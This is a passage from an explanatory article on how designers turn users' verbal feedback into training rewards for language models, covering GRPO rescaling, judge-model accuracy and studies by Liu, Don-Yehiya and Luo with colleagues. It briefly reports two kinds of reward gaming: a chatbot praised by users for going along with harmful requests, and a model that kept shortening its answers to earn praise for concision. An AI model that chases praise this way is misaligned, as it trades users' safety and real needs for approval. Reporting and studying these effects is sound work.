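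The simulated preferences were simple. For example, the student objected to bold text and numbered lists, and the teaching assistant objected to any answer shorter than 100 tokens (words or parts of words). A real user may be half satisfied, or pleased with the content but annoyed by the tone. The experiment suggests that three levels are enough for learning plain rules, but it leaves open whether they are enough for preferences that come in degrees.

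### Rescaling within a group

A designer who does want more than three levels may expect the training method to handle the scale. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for language models that Wang and colleagues also use for the votes, compares the rewards of several answers. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Adding a constant to every reward then has no effect, so the designer does not have to decide where to put zero. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number has no effect either.

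The distances between words still matter, however. Suppose a group contains three answers, which earn "bad", "good" and "excellent".

| Values for "bad", "good", "excellent" | "Bad" after rescaling | "Good" after rescaling | "Excellent" after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1, 2 | −1.34 | 0.27 | 1.07 |
| −1, 1, 10 | −0.91 | −0.49 | 1.39 |
| −10, 10, 50 | −1.07 | −0.27 | 1.34 |

Training makes the "good" answer more likely under the first set of values and less likely under the other two, where "good" falls below the group's average. The last row uses the values from the Mexican conversion table. A judge model that scores replies from 1 to 10 would have the same problem, because the gap between its scores for "good" and "excellent" determines whether a good answer counts as a success.

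### How reliable the judges are

A designer can check how often a judge model gets the valence of users' replies right by comparing its labels with human ones. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs, LMSYS and WildChat. They marked every user message after the first as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither. Later in a conversation, more than half of the messages contained feedback, and little of it was positive. Two labellers agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

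GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, did much worse. With a prompt from earlier research, it chose the correct label out of three for 30 per cent of messages. With a new prompt that included examples, it got 55 per cent right. Newer models would probably do better with either prompt. But both tests used the same model and conversations, so changing the prompt was enough to change the labels of many messages. If those labels served as rewards, editing the prompt would change the rewards, much as editing a conversion table would.

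A correct sentiment label can still be a bad reward. In both collections, the requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found users praising a chatbot for going along with harmful requests. A judge that marks this praise as positive is labeling it correctly, but using that label as a reward would encourage the chatbot to comply with such requests.

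The researchers also trained two small language models to favour the kinds of answers that users had praised and avoid those they had criticised. Trained on the LMSYS conversations, Vicuna-7B stayed at 6.09 on MT-Bench, a test of short questions, but fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. Mistral-7B improved slightly with LMSYS and considerably with WildChat.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of complaints helps. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had criticised, either with access to the complaint or from the original request alone, and trained the small models on the rewrites. The results were mixed for Vicuna-7B with WildChat data, where rewrites that used the complaint led to a better score on MT-Bench (6.86 against 6.38) but a worse one on WildBench (23.4 against 28.0).

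Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the judges for such disappointing results. They damaged good answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect, and had language models repair them with or without a user-style complaint. They also collected 1,000 real complaints from chatbot logs and had models repair the answers that had prompted them, again with or without the complaint.

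| Answers to repair | Model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately damaged | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Deliberately damaged | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Criticised by real users | Small | 26% | 53% |
| Criticised by real users | Large | 70% | 89% |

The complaints clearly helped. The researchers then took the cases in which only the repair made with the complaint had worked, and asked a stronger model which of the two answers was better. The stronger model chose the working answer only 54.6 per cent of the time for the large model's repairs of damaged answers, and 34 per cent of the time for answers that real users had criticised. It could also declare a tie, so it did not necessarily choose the faulty answer in all the other cases. The 34 per cent figure is uncertain too, because for real conversations the automatic check of whether a problem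 was fixed agreed poorly with human labels (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for damaged answers).

The judge in this comparison received the original request and the two answers but not the complaint, so it had to notice the fault by itself. It was less reliable on faults that a model had also failed to repair without help. This is a good reason to give a judge the user's reaction instead of asking it how good an answer is. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a reward model (a program that scores answers) preferred the rewrite informed by a complaint to the fresh one 19 per cent of the time when it had only the original request, and 48 per cent when it also had the complaint.

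Some complaints should not count against an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered real negative feedback for points that would apply to anyone who asked the same question, and 47.9 per cent passed. The rest was more like feedback from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A judge that votes −1 on the recipe penalises an answer with nothing wrong with it, although the same vote would be useful to an assistant that works only for that user.

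### Training on the words themselves

If numbers lose so much of what people say, a designer could try to train agents without them. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become a score of 0.8. They add that turning mixed or emotional remarks into numbers can be unclear or arbitrary.

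Their method trains a language model to produce an answer when it is given a request together with the comment that the answer received. After training, the user puts the comment she would like to make in front of her request, and the model produces the kind of answer that tends to earn it. In the ideal case, the probability of an answer o to a request x, given the comment c, is

π(o | x, c) ∝ π₀(o | x) × P(c | x, o)

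where π₀ is the original model and P(c | x, o) is the chance that the answer would receive that comment.

Suppose the original model gives a plain answer 80 per cent of the time and a better one 20 per cent of the time. A reviewer calls the plain answer "marvellous" one time in ten and the better one nine times in ten. If the user asks for a "marvellous" answer, each answer's original probability is multiplied by its chance of being called "marvellous". This gives 0.08 for the plain answer and 0.18 for the better one, so the model gives the better answer 69 per cent of the time. If the reviewer called every answer "marvellous", the better answer would stay at 20 per cent. A word's effect therefore depends on how selectively the reviewer uses it. A model trained on many reviewers would still blend their habits, unless its input also identified the reviewer.

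The mathematics still contains a numerical reward, even though nobody has to write it down. Luo and colleagues show that the formula is also the solution to an ordinary reward problem, in which the reward is log P(c | x, o) and the model is penalized for moving away from π₀. In the example, the reward for the better answer is 2.2 higher than for the plain one. The reviewer's habits determine that difference, and the designer chooses which comment to ask for.

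The group tested the method on mathematics and general reasoning, with comments written by GPT-5-nano, another small OpenAI model. Training on comments raised the starting model's average on five mathematics tests from 27.0 to 28.8 per cent. A second stage, in which the model was repeatedly prompted for well-reviewed answers and received new comments on them, raised it to 38.7 per cent, about the same as the 38.4 per cent reached by GRPO with GPT-5-nano's numerical scores. Comments in the style of ordinary users produced results 2.5 percentage points lower than comments in the style of professional reviewers.

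The trained model's accuracy depended on the comment it was given. On one of the mathematics tests, it got 68.5 per cent of answers right when the comment was wholly positive and 17.1 per cent when it was wholly negative. But these tasks have right answers, and the experiment compared praise with criticism instead of mild praise with strong praise, so it doesn't show that the model would learn the difference between "good" and "marvellous".

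In the experiment, GPT-5-nano also gave a score with each comment, and the group used the scores to pick which positive comments would later serve as targets for the model. They had to remove comments about length because, when the target was an answer that a reviewer would call concise, the model's answers became shorter, earned more praise for being concise, and became shorter still. Meta's chatbot had developed a similar habit with its goodbyes, so dropping the number doesn't prevent a system from learning the wrong lesson from praise.

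### What the designer still chooses

| System | What "good" becomes | "Marvellous" compared with "good" | Choices left to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* | A sentiment score that helps to estimate feature values | Higher, by VADER's scale | Multiplier, score for neutral remarks, list of features |
| Krening and colleagues | A label of "advice" | The same | Size of the marker, how long it lasts |
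| Han and colleagues | 1, if the user taps a heart | The same for one user | Which reaction counts, its weight, mix of training data |
| Wang and colleagues | +1, by majority vote | The same | Judge model, prompt, voting rule, number of levels |
| Luo and colleagues | Itself | Different if reviewers use the words differently | Comments to ask for, source of comments |

A language model has a large advantage over a list of words because it can take account of context. It can treat "you should have checked the file first" as criticism even though the sentence contains no word of blame. If it also receives a description of what the robot did, it could in principle recognise "oh, brilliant" as sarcasm when the robot has just hit the table leg. Designers can test these judgements because people largely agree on whether a remark was praise. Better models and prompts should reduce the error rate.

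Intensity is different because there is no agreed answer to check against. If a designer asks a judge model to score each remark from 1 to 10, it will produce a number for "marvellous", perhaps the same one every time, but that number will depend on the model's training text and the instructions in the prompt. A rubric that reserves 10 for delighted users and gives 7 to satisfied ones is a conversion table written in sentences. Without a rubric, the conversion depends on what the model learned in training, which nobody can read, whereas the Mexican group's table was easy to inspect and dispute.

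This may be why most of these systems, like Policy Shaping, keep only the sign of the feedback. A judge could instead use a record of what the same person had said before to work out whether "marvellous" is rare praise from her or her usual way of saying yes. None of the judges in these studies did so.
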